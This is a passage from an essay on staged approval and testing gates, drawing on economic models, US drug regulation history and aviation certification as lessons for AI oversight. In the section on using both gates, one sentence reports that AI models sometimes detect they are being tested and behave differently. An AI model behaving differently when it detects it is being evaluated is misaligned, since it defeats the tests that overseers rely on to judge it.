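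Gans also assumes that damage grows in proportion to adoption, so a small trial can do only a little harm. The break-ins during AI testing in 2026 fit this assumption poorly, since very few people were using the models at the time. Gans's paper mostly concerns gradual harms such as job losses and misinformation, and a footnote links catastrophic risk mainly to artificial general intelligence, not to the AI of the day. The argument is strongest for gradual harms and should not be applied to a single irreparable failure. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) finds the same gap in machine learning theory, nearly all of which assumes that a learner can recover from any mistake.

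In practice, reversibility is usually a matter of cost. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) models a regulator who can block an activity now or undo it later, once its effects are clear. In the basic version of the model, blocking the activity now is right only if it looks harmful on average and undoing it would cost more than a certain amount. That amount rises with uncertainty, because the regulator can learn more by letting the activity go ahead. This result relies on the regulator being able to act before too much damage is done.

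Companies can make an approval harder to withdraw. Ottaviani and Wickelgren describe how Facebook began to integrate its platform with WhatsApp after buying it, which would make a later break-up more expensive. A regulator that grants an approval on the basis that it can be withdrawn therefore has to keep withdrawal affordable for as long as the approval lasts.

### Using both gates

A developer can also test at both points. In this example, the early test misses 60% of faults. If the late test catches 80% of those, only 12% get past both, compared with 20% for the late test alone. The developer pays for two tests and for the false alarms at each, so the total cost is 14.33 plus 0.024 for every unit of E. Testing at both points costs less than the late test alone once E exceeds about 36, and less than the early test alone until E reaches about 857. Between those values, it is the cheapest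 of the three options.

This calculation assumes that the tests miss faults independently. Suppose instead that the late test catches every fault the early one would have caught. Then 20% of faults still get through both tests, and the early test helps only by finding some faults sooner.

| E | Early gate only | Late gate only | Both, independent tests | Both, fully overlapping tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
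| 0 | 34.9 | 13.8 | 14.3 | 18.3 |
| 100 | 34.9 | 17.8 | 16.7 | 20.3 |
| 300 | 34.9 | 25.8 | 21.5 | 24.3 |
| 600 | 34.9 | 37.8 | 28.7 | 30.3 |
| 900 | 34.9 | 49.8 | 35.9 | 36.3 |

With fully overlapping tests, adding the second gate to the late one is worthwhile only if E exceeds 225. Most real pairs of tests probably overlap only partly. Monticello and colleagues found that animal results predicted human ones better when a rodent and a non-rodent species agreed, so the second species added some information. Williams and colleagues note that AI models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently. This can make AI tests overlap, because a model that recognises both tests could pass both, and the developer would learn very little from the second pass.

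A second test can provide more independent evidence if it is of a different kind from the first, such as limited real use. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that the best policy has two steps. A regulator first decides whether a system can go straight to release or needs a trial with a limited number of users, and then uses the results of any trial to decide whether to release it widely or withdraw it. In their model, unlike Gans's, a small trial can provide a lot of information. In one version of their formula, a trial with a hundredth of the users needed for certainty still has a 10% chance of producing the information. They assume, as Gans does in the favourable case, that withdrawal ends the harm.

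Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, drop that assumption and treat every expansion as permanent. They recommend a cap on how far a technology can expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The cap gives the best worst-case guarantee, even if the company knows more than the regulator and is more willing to take risks. The regulator must still work out how much expansion to allow, and the paper leaves open where the limits should be.

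## Deciding which tests can block a product: the record of drug regulation

The calculations so far assumed that a product that fails its test does not go ahead. Somebody has to decide which tests can block a product, and a young industry has no long record to guide that decision. US drug regulation began in the same position. Since 1906, Congress and the FDA have changed the requirements for selling a drug several times, usually after people died, and recently they have begun to phase out one of the oldest required tests.

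### From seizing drugs to checking them first

Meadows (2006), in *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*, explains that the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 did not require companies to send the government anything before selling a medicine. Officials could act only once a medicine was on sale, and they had to prove that its label was false or misleading. In 1911 the Supreme Court narrowed the law, ruling in a case about a supposed cancer cure that the ban on false labels covered claims about a drug's ingredients but not its healing powers. Congress then banned false claims of a cure, but only where the seller intended to defraud.

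Intent was very hard to prove. In the 1930s the FDA took to court the maker of Banbar, a horsetail extract that some diabetics took instead of insulin. The maker produced letters from grateful customers. According to Junod, in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, officials matched some of these letters with death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes. The maker still won, because the deaths did not prove that he knew his product was worthless.

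A Senate bill to replace the 1906 act had been stalled since 1933. In 1937, a Tennessee company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early drug against bacterial infections, dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze. According to FDLI's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary*, the company released 240 gallons without any toxicity tests. The product, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed 107 people. The FDA could seize it only on the technicality that "elixir" implied it contained alcohol, which it didn't.

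The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 made companies submit evidence of safety before sale. It required "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" but did not specify any particular test. Congress assumed that most new drugs would reach the market, so a company could start selling if the FDA did not object within 60 days, which the agency could extend to 180.

The case for this gate rested largely on one disaster, but that was enough evidence to justify it. Almost any toxicity test would have given warning of the poison. People could see that skipping such tests was reckless without knowing how well they predict harm in general.

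### Thalidomide and the missing gate before trials

By the late 1950s, it was clear that the 1938 rules demanded little. Senator Estes Kefauver's hearings on the drug industry first examined high prices, then poor research. The FDA's chief counsel later recalled that, to investigate a drug, a company physician would hand samples to local doctors, and one would write back, "I tried it out on eight patients and they all got along fine."

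In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on the market in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA medical officer, refused to approve it because there was little clinical evidence and not enough data on long-term toxicity. If nobody at the agency had objected in time, Merrell could have begun selling it. In 1961, foreign health officials linked the drug to severe birth defects, and there were eventually thousands of cases worldwide.

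The requirement for approval before sale kept thalidomide off the American market, but the drug still harmed Americans at the experimental stage, which officials were not controlling. FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* reports that Merrell had distributed thalidomide to nearly 20,000 patients without the agency's knowledge, and that officials found 17 cases of birth defects linked to it in the United States. Many patients did not know that the drug was experimental.

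The 1962 amendments and the regulations around them closed that gap. A company now had to give the FDA preliminary safety data and a study plan before testing a drug on people, and investigators generally had to get their subjects' informed consent. Congress also ended approval by default, so a drug could not go on sale until the FDA approved it. Companies also had to prove that a drug was both safe and effective.

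The requirement to prove that a drug works had little to do with thalidomide, which caused a scandal because it was dangerous, not because it failed to make people sleep. The requirement came from evidence that Kefauver's witnesses had already given. The disaster explains the timing of the new law better than its content. In Meadows's account, an FDA official explains that thalidomide put the drug law "in play" and so gave Congress the opportunity to make larger changes.

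### How the controlled trial gained the power to block

A controlled trial compares people who get a treatment with similar people who do not. Without a comparison, a doctor cannot tell whether eight patients recovered because of the drug or would have recovered anyway. The method was available well before the law required it. In a trial published in 1948, the British statistician A. Bradford Hill tested streptomycin as a treatment for tuberculosis, randomly assigning patients to the drug or a comparison group. The drug was too scarce to give to everyone, which helped justify withholding it from some patients. Even so, one expert estimated in 1951 that 45% of clinical trials had no control group.

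The 1962 law required "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled" studies but did not define those terms. The lack of definitions caused trouble when the FDA tried to apply the new standard to drugs it had cleared since 1938 on safety alone. Courts blocked its early attempts to remove some of them, and the agency faced a formal hearing for each one. In 1970 it issued regulations that defined a well-controlled study and ruled out uncontrolled studies as proof of effect. A company that wanted a hearing had to show positive results from at least two clinical studies. The courts accepted these rules. By the end of 1971, the FDA had reviewed dozens of requests and found none with enough evidence to justify a hearing.

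The controlled trial became fully binding about eight years after Congress demanded it, once the FDA had written down what would count as passing. Microsoft's history of drug testing describes this system as a set of minimum experiments backed by a possible state veto. With only the veto, companies would not have known what they had to show, and judges would not have been convinced.

The review of older drugs also showed how many ineffective ones the FDA had cleared on safety alone. Thirty panels of experts examined about 3,400 formulations between 1966 and 1969. After more data, some new trials and many legal disputes, the FDA concluded that about a third of the new drugs it had cleared between 1938 and 1962 did not work. Injury records would have revealed little of this, because a useless drug may do no visible harm while the patient goes without a better one.

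### Why there are three phases

The FDA defined the phases of human testing more clearly in its 1963 regulations. As the political scientist Daniel Carpenter describes them in a Microsoft podcast, *AI Testing and Evaluation* (Sullivan, Carpenter and colleagues), phase 1 usually tests the drug in volunteers who do not have the disease. Phase 2 tests it in patients, often alongside a comparison group, to learn more about its safety and a little about whether it works. Phase 3 usually consists of large randomised trials.

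The results of each phase help justify giving the drug to a larger group in the next. It would be hard to defend giving a drug to 3,000 patients before anyone knew what dose the body could tolerate. But a trial with 20 volunteers cannot show whether a drug prevents heart attacks, since few or none of them would have one during the trial. Besides informing the FDA's decision on whether to approve a drug, the trials supply the use, dose and method of administration stated in the approval.

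Even phase 3 trials miss rare harms. If all 3,000 people in a large trial take the drug, a side effect that affects one person in 1,000 has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once. For one that affects one in 10,000, the chance is only about 26%, and a single case might look like bad luck. If a million people then take the drug, about 100 of them will suffer the rarer one. Approval for sale therefore widens exposure once more, which is why drug companies must keep reporting side effects afterwards.

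### The heart drugs that passed the wrong test

Trials that wait for deaths or heart attacks take a long time, so researchers often use a surrogate, a quicker measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack looked like a good surrogate because survivors who have many of them are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs could suppress the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect those drugs to save lives.

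The FDA approved one of them, flecainide, in 1985 for a more serious rhythm disorder. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that early safety data had already linked it to new rhythm problems, especially in people with heart disease. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, tested whether suppressing the extra beats prevented deaths.

Its design was unusually well suited to that question because everyone in the main trial had already passed the surrogate test. The investigators recruited people who had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none. Each patient first tried the study drugs to see whether one suppressed the extra beats. According to *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients had entered this stage by March 30, 1989, and a drug had worked for 1,727 (75%). Only those patients went on to the main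 trial, where the investigators randomly assigned them to an active drug or a placebo.

After an average of 10 months, patients on encainide or flecainide were dying at more than twice the rate of those on placebo, so the investigators stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final totals.

| Outcome | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests, 1989 report | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) |
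| All deaths, 1989 report | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
| All deaths, final report | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |

In the final figures, there was about one extra death for every 21 people who took the drugs. The drugs did suppress the extra beats, so a stricter surrogate test would not have helped. The assumption that suppressing them would keep people alive was wrong. A third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial, and *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how the investigators changed the rules to enrol patients at higher risk. That part of the trial also ended early, with more deaths among those on the drug.

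The result can be applied too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review article, accepts that the trial justified the FDA's boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a drug's label, for people with a previous heart attack and a weakened heart. But it argues that doctors then avoided flecainide in other heart conditions that the trial had not studied. A test result from one group of patients, whether a pass or a fail, may be little guide to how the drug will affect another group.

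Surrogates are useful because some patients would die waiting for a trial that measures deaths. But before regulators approve a product based on a surrogate, someone needs to have checked that improving the surrogate improves the real outcome. A correlation is not enough. Extra heartbeats did predict death, but suppressing them with these drugs made death more likely.

### Selling first and proving later

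In 1992, three years after the first results of the heart trial, the FDA formally accepted surrogates for some urgent cases. Under accelerated approval, it can approve a drug for a serious disease on an encouraging sign such as tumour shrinkage, before anyone has shown that patients live longer or better. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to check the benefit. Companies could therefore start selling a drug before producing all the evidence that the 1962 law had required.

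The weakness was that the later evidence might never come. Once a drug is on sale, its maker earns money from it whether or not the confirmatory trial makes progress, and patients have less reason to join a trial that might give them something else. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports criticism that companies often finished these trials late and sometimes never finished them. According to Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA*, some companies had not settled on a study plan or enrolled a single patient more than a year after approval. The FDA could withdraw such a drug, but that meant taking away a treatment that might be working.

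Congress moved part of the requirement back to before approval in a law enacted on December 29, 2022 (Cooley, *FDORA Changes to the FDA Accelerated Approval Program*, 2023). The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug, or within a set time afterwards. The law also lets the agency withdraw approval faster if the benefit does not appear. In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway*, on when it will consider a trial under way.

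This is a useful compromise for other industries to study. Patients still get the drug before the proof is complete, but the company has to start collecting the proof while it still needs the FDA's approval. The trial may still go unfinished or produce an unclear result.

The accelerated pathway's automatic duty to confirm a drug's benefit does not cover regular approvals, even when they rely on a surrogate. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a study in the medical journal JAMA which found that most approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were regular ones, for expanded uses and based on surrogates. Whether an approval is regular or accelerated can therefore be a poor guide to how much anyone knows about the drug.

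### Do deadlines make reviewers careless?

In 1992 Congress also set deadlines for FDA reviews. Drug companies began paying fees that let the agency hire more staff, and in return it promised to review nine out of ten applications on time. The limit was six months for priority drugs and 12 months, later cut to ten, for others. A missed deadline no longer meant automatic approval, as it had before 1962, but the agency could lose part of its income if it missed its targets. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

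In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn suggested in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that review deadlines had made approvals less safe. They found that 14% of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. A severe problem meant a boxed warning or withdrawal from the market.

The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers. An agency official also objected that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter then corrected the data. He admitted that his team had missed four or five boxed warnings but said many were also missing from the FDA's own records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226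 others.

Those percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few misplaced warnings can change the comparison a lot. The two sides also seem to have disagreed about which drugs belonged in which group. Only 88 of 314 drugs counted as near the deadline, which is odd if the vast majority of approvals came at the deadline.

A larger follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), found that approvals bunch up near review deadlines. Among priority drugs still under review, the rate of approval in the sixth month was eight times that in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had dropped roughly twelvefold. There was no such peak before the deadlines existed. In a comparison of 337 drugs that allowed for the disease, the novelty of the treatment and the company's experience, those approved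 in the last two months before a deadline had about three times the odds of a new boxed warning and seven times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The team suspected that warnings and plans for managing risks got too little attention in the final rush.

In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that this data set also contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting both problems, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so both sides had some stake in the result.

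There is good evidence that approvals bunch just before the deadline, but no proof that this causes harm. Difficult drugs may both take until the deadline to review and be more likely to cause problems later, which would produce the same pattern without any carelessness. Even if deadlines do cause harm, faster access to good drugs might outweigh it, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge. In 2008 the FDA sensibly began letting its managers miss a deadline when necessary. A regulator with a fixed deadline should probably be able to ask for more time without being punished.

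### The cost of waiting for proof

Critics of strict gates usually object that they delay useful drugs and prevent others from ever appearing. For about two decades after 1962, critics argued over whether Americans were getting new medicines later than people in other countries. Carpenter takes the concern seriously. He says in the podcast that if regulators think only about what can go wrong, development can become so slow or expensive that some drugs no longer seem worth the investment. The patients those drugs would have helped are hard to count.

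Some of the delay came from waiting for FDA review, not from the tests. User fees allowed the agency to increase its reviewing staff by 60%, and reviews became much faster without any change in the legal standard of proof. An industry that complains about slow approvals should therefore find out which step is slow, because dropping a test will not help much if the delay is in reviewing the results.

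Uncertainty about the standard is also a problem. In October 2026 the FDA released a new plan for reviewing drugs for rare diseases, which may have too few patients for a large trial. In *FDA 'reset' continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*, Jensen (2026) reports one analyst's view that the plan could make approvals less of a "guessing game" for investors.

Carpenter replies that more is at stake than speed and safety. Patients and doctors cannot easily tell from their own experience whether a drug works. Without the FDA's veto, he argues, companies would run fewer randomised trials, and people would know less about the drugs they take and have less confidence in them. The useless drugs cleared before 1962 support his argument, since many companies relied on friendly letters from doctors when those were enough.

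But the reply doesn't show that every required trial is worth the delay. Good evidence can also come after approval, as it did from the heart trial, a government-supported study that began after flecainide went on sale. Carpenter himself is open to smaller final trials and more use of surrogates, provided that somebody follows up after approval. That seems right for a disease with no good treatment, where waiting is dangerous, but it is harder to justify for a drug that healthy people would take for years.

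### Retiring the animal tests

When Congress began requiring proof of effect, it also required animal tests before human trials, but for a different reason. The 1938 act had not required such tests. At Kefauver's hearings, the pharmacologist Louis Lasagna had called it reprehensible to use people as the first animals in toxicity tests simply to save time and money. His argument was about who should bear the first risk. It did not depend on measuring how well animal tests predict harm in people, and systematic comparisons came much later.

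Later studies by Monticello and Atkins and their colleagues reached different conclusions about how far a clean result in animals can be trusted. Their findings only weakly support requiring the same kind of test for every drug.

The FDA Modernization Act 2.0, part of the same December 2022 spending law that tightened accelerated approval, replaced the explicit requirement for animal tests with one for "nonclinical tests", which include animal studies, cell cultures, computer models and chips lined with living human tissue. In April 2025 the FDA published a roadmap for making animal studies the exception within three to five years. It starts with monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made versions of immune proteins, which often act on human targets that animals lack.

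Neither step banned animal tests or made any particular substitute sufficient. A company that skips animal tests still has to persuade reviewers that the first human dose is reasonably safe. Compounds dropped after animal tests never reached people, so it is hard to say how much protection the old test provided, and so how good a replacement has to be. Running old and new tests side by side for a while would help, although it would delay the savings.

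The case for requiring controlled trials is much stronger than the case for requiring animal tests. A controlled trial measures the outcome that matters in the kind of people who will use the drug, and it can show that a plausible belief is wrong. Animal tests became binding because officials wanted some check before the first human dose and had little else to use. Regulators of a young industry will often be in the same position. They can still require evidence that a product is safe enough to try on people, while leaving the choice of test open to revision.

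The 1938 act required tests by "all methods reasonably applicable" without specifying which ones, and companies responded with testimonials. Under the later arrangement, which worked better, Congress decided what companies had to show, and the FDA defined an acceptable study in regulations it could rewrite as methods improved. For animal tests, however, Congress had written the method into the law itself, and removing it took 60 years.

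## How aviation divides approval into steps

Drug regulators limit early risk by limiting the number of patients. Aviation regulators do something similar with test flights, but they also divide approval into separate certificates. In the United States, one covers an aircraft's design, another covers the factory, and a third covers each aircraft the factory builds. A bad part can therefore keep one aircraft on the ground without requiring regulators to reconsider the design.

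### The US sequence

| Step | What it allows | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental certificate | Flying a prototype for research or to show compliance | Enough about the aircraft and the planned flights for the FAA to set limits that protect the public |
| Type certificate | Approval of the design, on which the later steps depend | The design, test reports and calculations showing that it meets the rules |
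| Production certificate | Making copies of the approved design | An FAA audit of the company's organisation, factory and quality system |
| Airworthiness certificate | Flying one particular aircraft in normal service | That aircraft matches the approved design and is in a safe condition |
| Airworthiness directive | Continued flight, if the owner carries out the order | Evidence of an unsafe condition in aircraft already in use |

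The type certificate requires most of the work. Under the rules in the eCFR, an applicant generally has to meet the standards in force on the day it applies. The application lasts five years for a large airliner and three for most other aircraft, so the maker knows what it has to show. If the design has a novel feature that the standards don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The FAA must also find that nothing about the aircraft makes it unsafe for its category, so it can refuse a dangerous design even if it meets every written standard.

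Only some tests can block an aircraft's approval. Paul Alp, writing for Microsoft, separates tests that help engineers develop a design from tests that show compliance with the rules. If a part breaks in a development test, the test has usually been useful, because the engineers can now fix the part. Makers can also show compliance without a test, for example by analysis or inspection.

A production certificate saves a lot of inspection. The FAA's *Production Certificates* explains that a company with only a type certificate may build aircraft for up to six months, but must offer each one to the FAA for inspection. Once it has a production certificate, it can get an airworthiness certificate for each new aircraft "without further showing". The FAA then focuses on the production system rather than on each aircraft, which works only as long as the company keeps running the system the way it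 did when the FAA audited it.

Approval continues after an aircraft enters service. The law firm Daeryun Law describes an airworthiness directive as a legally enforceable order to correct an unsafe condition. It can require an inspection, a modification, a new part or operating limits. The directive is also a binding gate, because an owner who ignores it is not allowed to fly the aircraft.

### Widening the limits in flight

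A new aircraft has a planned range of speeds, altitudes and loads, which engineers call its envelope. *The Right Stuff for AI* (O'Connor, 2023) describes how test pilots begin in the middle of the envelope, where engineers trust their predictions most. After taxi tests at low and high speed, the first flight is often just a take-off, a short circuit of the airfield and a landing.

The testers then go a little faster or higher, compare the measurements with the predictions, and decide whether to take the next step. For example, they test this way for flutter, a vibration that can draw energy from the airflow until it tears off a wing or tail. At each speed, the crew shakes the structure slightly, and engineers measure how quickly the shaking dies away. If it dies away more slowly as the speed rises, they can estimate the speed at which it would stop dying away before the aircraft reaches that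 speed. They then keep the aircraft well below it.

The results also set the limits for ordinary pilots. O'Connor, a former Air Force flight test engineer, points out that a fighter that can fly at twice the speed of sound should rarely do so.

This method works only if a small step produces a small change in behaviour, or at least some warning of a large one. It also reveals only dangers that appear during the test flights. Metal fatigue, the slow growth of cracks under repeated loads, may take thousands of flights to appear, so engineers have to test for it on the ground.

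### The Comet's misleading test

The British de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as the airliners of its day, and the pressure difference between its cabin and the outside air was about 50% greater than usual. The main account of what went wrong is the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955).

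The rules required a cabin to withstand one and a third times its working pressure without permanent damage, but de Havilland tested two cabin sections to twice the working pressure. The company believed that a cabin that survived this would not fail from fatigue at normal pressure, and the Air Registration Board, which set the British standards, agreed. De Havilland also put the front section through about 2,000 cycles at slightly more than working pressure, but did so to check that it held pressure, not to measure its fatigue life. Passenger service began on May 2, 1952.

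The proper fatigue test came only after that. By mid-1952, engineers had begun to realise that strength tests might not be enough, and in June 1953 the Board proposed a test of 15,000 cycles. From July, de Havilland applied working pressure to the same front section about 16,000 more times. In September the skin cracked at the corner of a window, after some 18,000 cycles in all. The result looked very reassuring, because de Havilland expected an aircraft to make about 10,000 pressurised flights in its life, and no Comet had yet made more than about 800.

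On January 10, 1954, a Comet broke up near the island of Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, BOAC, suspended its Comet services, and a committee reviewed the possible causes and thought fire was the most likely. It also considered fatigue, mainly in the wings, but de Havilland's senior engineers still thought the 18,000 cycles had ruled out fatigue in the cabin. The Comets returned to service on March 23 with changes meant to cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested". On April 8, a second Comet broke up near Naples after only 900 pressurised flights, killing another 21 people. The government then withdrew the Comet's certificate.

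Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory, put a whole Comet cabin in a tank of water and pumped more water in and out of the cabin to imitate flights. They used water because a cabin full of air would have burst like a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. The cabin failed at the corner of a window after 3,060 pressurised flights, 1,230 in service and 1,830 simulated in the tank. Wreckage from the Elba crash also showed fatigue near the corner of a window in the cabin roof.

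The earlier specimen had lasted about six times as long because a strength test, which no Comet in service had undergone, had made it more resistant to fatigue. When de Havilland raised the specimen to twice the working pressure, the metal at the window corners stretched permanently while the metal around it sprang back. At normal pressure afterwards, those corners carried less stress than the corners of a new cabin.

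De Havilland's chief structural engineer knew that this could happen but thought the margin was so large that it did not matter. The court considered that reasonable given what engineers knew then. It called the stretching "at any rate a partial explanation" because there were other problems, such as a stiff bulkhead at the end of the test section, close to the windows, which may have changed the stresses around them. But the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* calls the reuse of the specimen the significant misstep.

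A single specimen would have been weak evidence even without the stretching. The investigators expected the lives of supposedly identical structures under high stress to vary by at least nine to one. If that range applied here and the specimen happened to be one of the strongest, it could last 18,000 cycles while other cabins failed at 2,000.

The court recommended calculating stresses in more detail, measuring them with many more strain gauges, and testing two complete cabins, one for strength and one for fatigue. In July 1956 the British rules began to require a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not already undergone strength tests. Standards now also require designers to assume that some damage will occur and show that the structure stays safe until an inspection can find it, so a mistaken estimate of fatigue life is less likely to be fatal.

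The Comet needed mandatory approval before entering service, but the approval process did not include a valid test for the fault that caused the Elba crash. The decision to return the aircraft to service after that crash is harder to defend. Regulators accepted a long list of repairs without knowing the cause, and the one test that might have led them to examine the cabin more closely was misleading.

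### The 737 MAX and a late change

The timing of the review was the weak point in the approval of Boeing's 737 MAX. The aircraft was an updated version of a model first approved in the 1960s, and the FAA approved it as an amendment to the existing type certificate. The eCFR requires a new certificate only when a change is so extensive that the FAA needs to check compliance almost from the beginning. This generally makes sense because repeating every old test would waste effort, but it makes the review depend on someone recognising which changes matter.

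The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. The first version worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, during flight testing, Boeing extended it to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A false reading from a single sensor could now trigger it repeatedly.

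Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and counter it within about four seconds, using a procedure they already knew. Its simulator tests moved the tail but did not reproduce the stall warning and conflicting instrument readings that a failed sensor would also cause. Pilots in a real failure would have to work out what was wrong while dealing with both, and the manual did not describe MCAS.

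The US Transportation Department's inspector general later found that some FAA flight test staff knew about the 2016 change, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not. Boeing had not sent them certification documents describing it. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017 based on a partly outdated assessment.

In October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots of the procedure, and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing another 157. The directive had relied on the same assumption about pilots that had already failed. The FAA's decision is harder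 to excuse than the decision to let the Comet fly again, because the FAA, unlike the Comet officials, had a good idea of the cause.

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. Makers of large airliners must tell the FAA about any system that can change the aircraft's path without a command from the pilots. They must also report later design changes that would materially alter what they have already submitted. The FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour before it lets the manufacturer's own staff make certain decisions about critical design features. The duty to report late changes is the most useful part for other industries, because an approval becomes less reliable the more the product sold differs from the one the regulator reviewed.

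### Letting twin-engine aircraft fly further

Aviation regulators have also loosened a rule as evidence came in. From 1953, US rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flight of a suitable airport at single-engine speed. The piston engines of the time failed fairly often. Jet engines proved much more reliable, and the FAA extended the limit in steps.

| From | Limit for approved twin-engine aircraft | Engine shutdowns that now trigger an investigation |
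|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 60 minutes | None |
| 1985 | 120 minutes | More than 0.05 per 1,000 engine hours |
| 1988 | 180 minutes | More than 0.03 per 1,000 engine hours |
| 2007 | Beyond 180 minutes, up to a limit set for each design | More than 0.02 per 1,000 engine hours |

The shutdown rate matters because it largely determines how likely a twin-engine plane is to lose both engines. At 0.03 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, the chance that one of the two engines stops during a ten-hour flight is roughly one in 1,700. The chance that the other then stops within three hours is about one in 11,000. If the two failures are independent, both happen on about one flight in 19 million.

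An airplane's two engines may not fail independently. Bad fuel can stop both, and so can a mechanic who makes the same mistake on each. Approval for long flights therefore also covers the airline's maintenance, including precautions against one person doing the same job on both engines. In 1988, an airline seeking 180-minute approval normally needed a year's experience at 120 minutes, so it had to show that its own operation worked, in addition to the engine.

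This is close to an ideal staged approval. Each extension relied on a measurement directly related to the danger, gathered from many flights under the previous limit, and regulators kept watching it afterwards. They could also tighten the limits for one aircraft or airline without grounding every twin-engine plane.

In 1995 the FAA approved the Boeing 777 to fly routes up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport before it had carried any paying passengers. Boeing and its engine supplier had done extensive extra testing in place of the usual years of service. The exception was reasonable by then because a decade of long twin-engine flights had taught engineers which failures to look for, and the tests had improved as a result.

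### Air taxis before certification

Electric air taxis have no such record. Many take off like a helicopter and then fly on wings like an aeroplane, so the existing rules for either type do not quite fit. For unusual classes of aircraft, the FAA can combine suitable parts of its existing standards and add others that give an equivalent level of safety. Applications can then proceed without a complete new rulebook, but makers have to wait for the FAA to decide what they must show.

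Progress has been slow. AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) reports that Uber's air taxi division originally expected service in 2023, and that by December 1, 2026 no air taxi of this kind had an FAA type certificate.

A June 2025 executive order created a pilot programme that allows some operations before aircraft are certified. In March 2026 the FAA chose eight projects, led by state and local bodies, which will run for three years from the first operation. The FAA's *eIPP Announcement Fact Sheet* says the programme is "not a mechanism to bypass certification requirements", and every aircraft must already be going through type certification. But AIN's *FAA eVTOL Integration Pilot Program Flips the Script on AAM Certification* (2026) calls it a significant departure, because companies can do commercial work under experimental approvals before they have the certificate. Both descriptions are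 fair, since makers still need the certificate but can now make paid flights before they get it.

The early flights mostly carried cargo and medical supplies. In July 2026, two electric aeroplanes made by Beta Technologies relayed a genetically modified pig heart from Virginia to Baltimore. Those aircraft use a runway, so they are not air taxis in the usual sense. In late August, a hybrid-electric cargo aircraft made the programme's first uncrewed flights, in Louisiana. Starting with cargo limits the number of people on board, but it does less to protect people on the ground.

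AIN's *Joby and Archer Push eVTOL Passenger Flights to 2027* (2026) reports that Joby Aviation may carry paying passengers under the programme only once FAA test pilots have begun flying its aircraft for certification. Joby expects those pilots to start training in the first half of 2027. Archer plans to use a separate experimental certificate, meant for showing an aircraft to possible customers. In November 2026 that certificate covered only runway take-offs and landings. Before applying to carry people on vertical flights, Archer must complete a piloted change from hovering to flight on the wings and log 50 hours of flight tests.

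Joby's condition is better timed, in principle, because it involves the regulator's own pilots before the public. But starting official testing does not mean passing it, and Joby says this phase typically takes six to 18 months. Fifty flight hours are enough to find handling problems but far too few to measure rare failures. An aircraft that had one serious failure in every 1,000 hours, a terrible rate for an airliner, would still have about a 95% chance of flying 50 hours without one. The case for allowing passengers that early has to rest on the design analysis and ground tests, with the flight hours as a check on them.

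### Why the steps work in aviation

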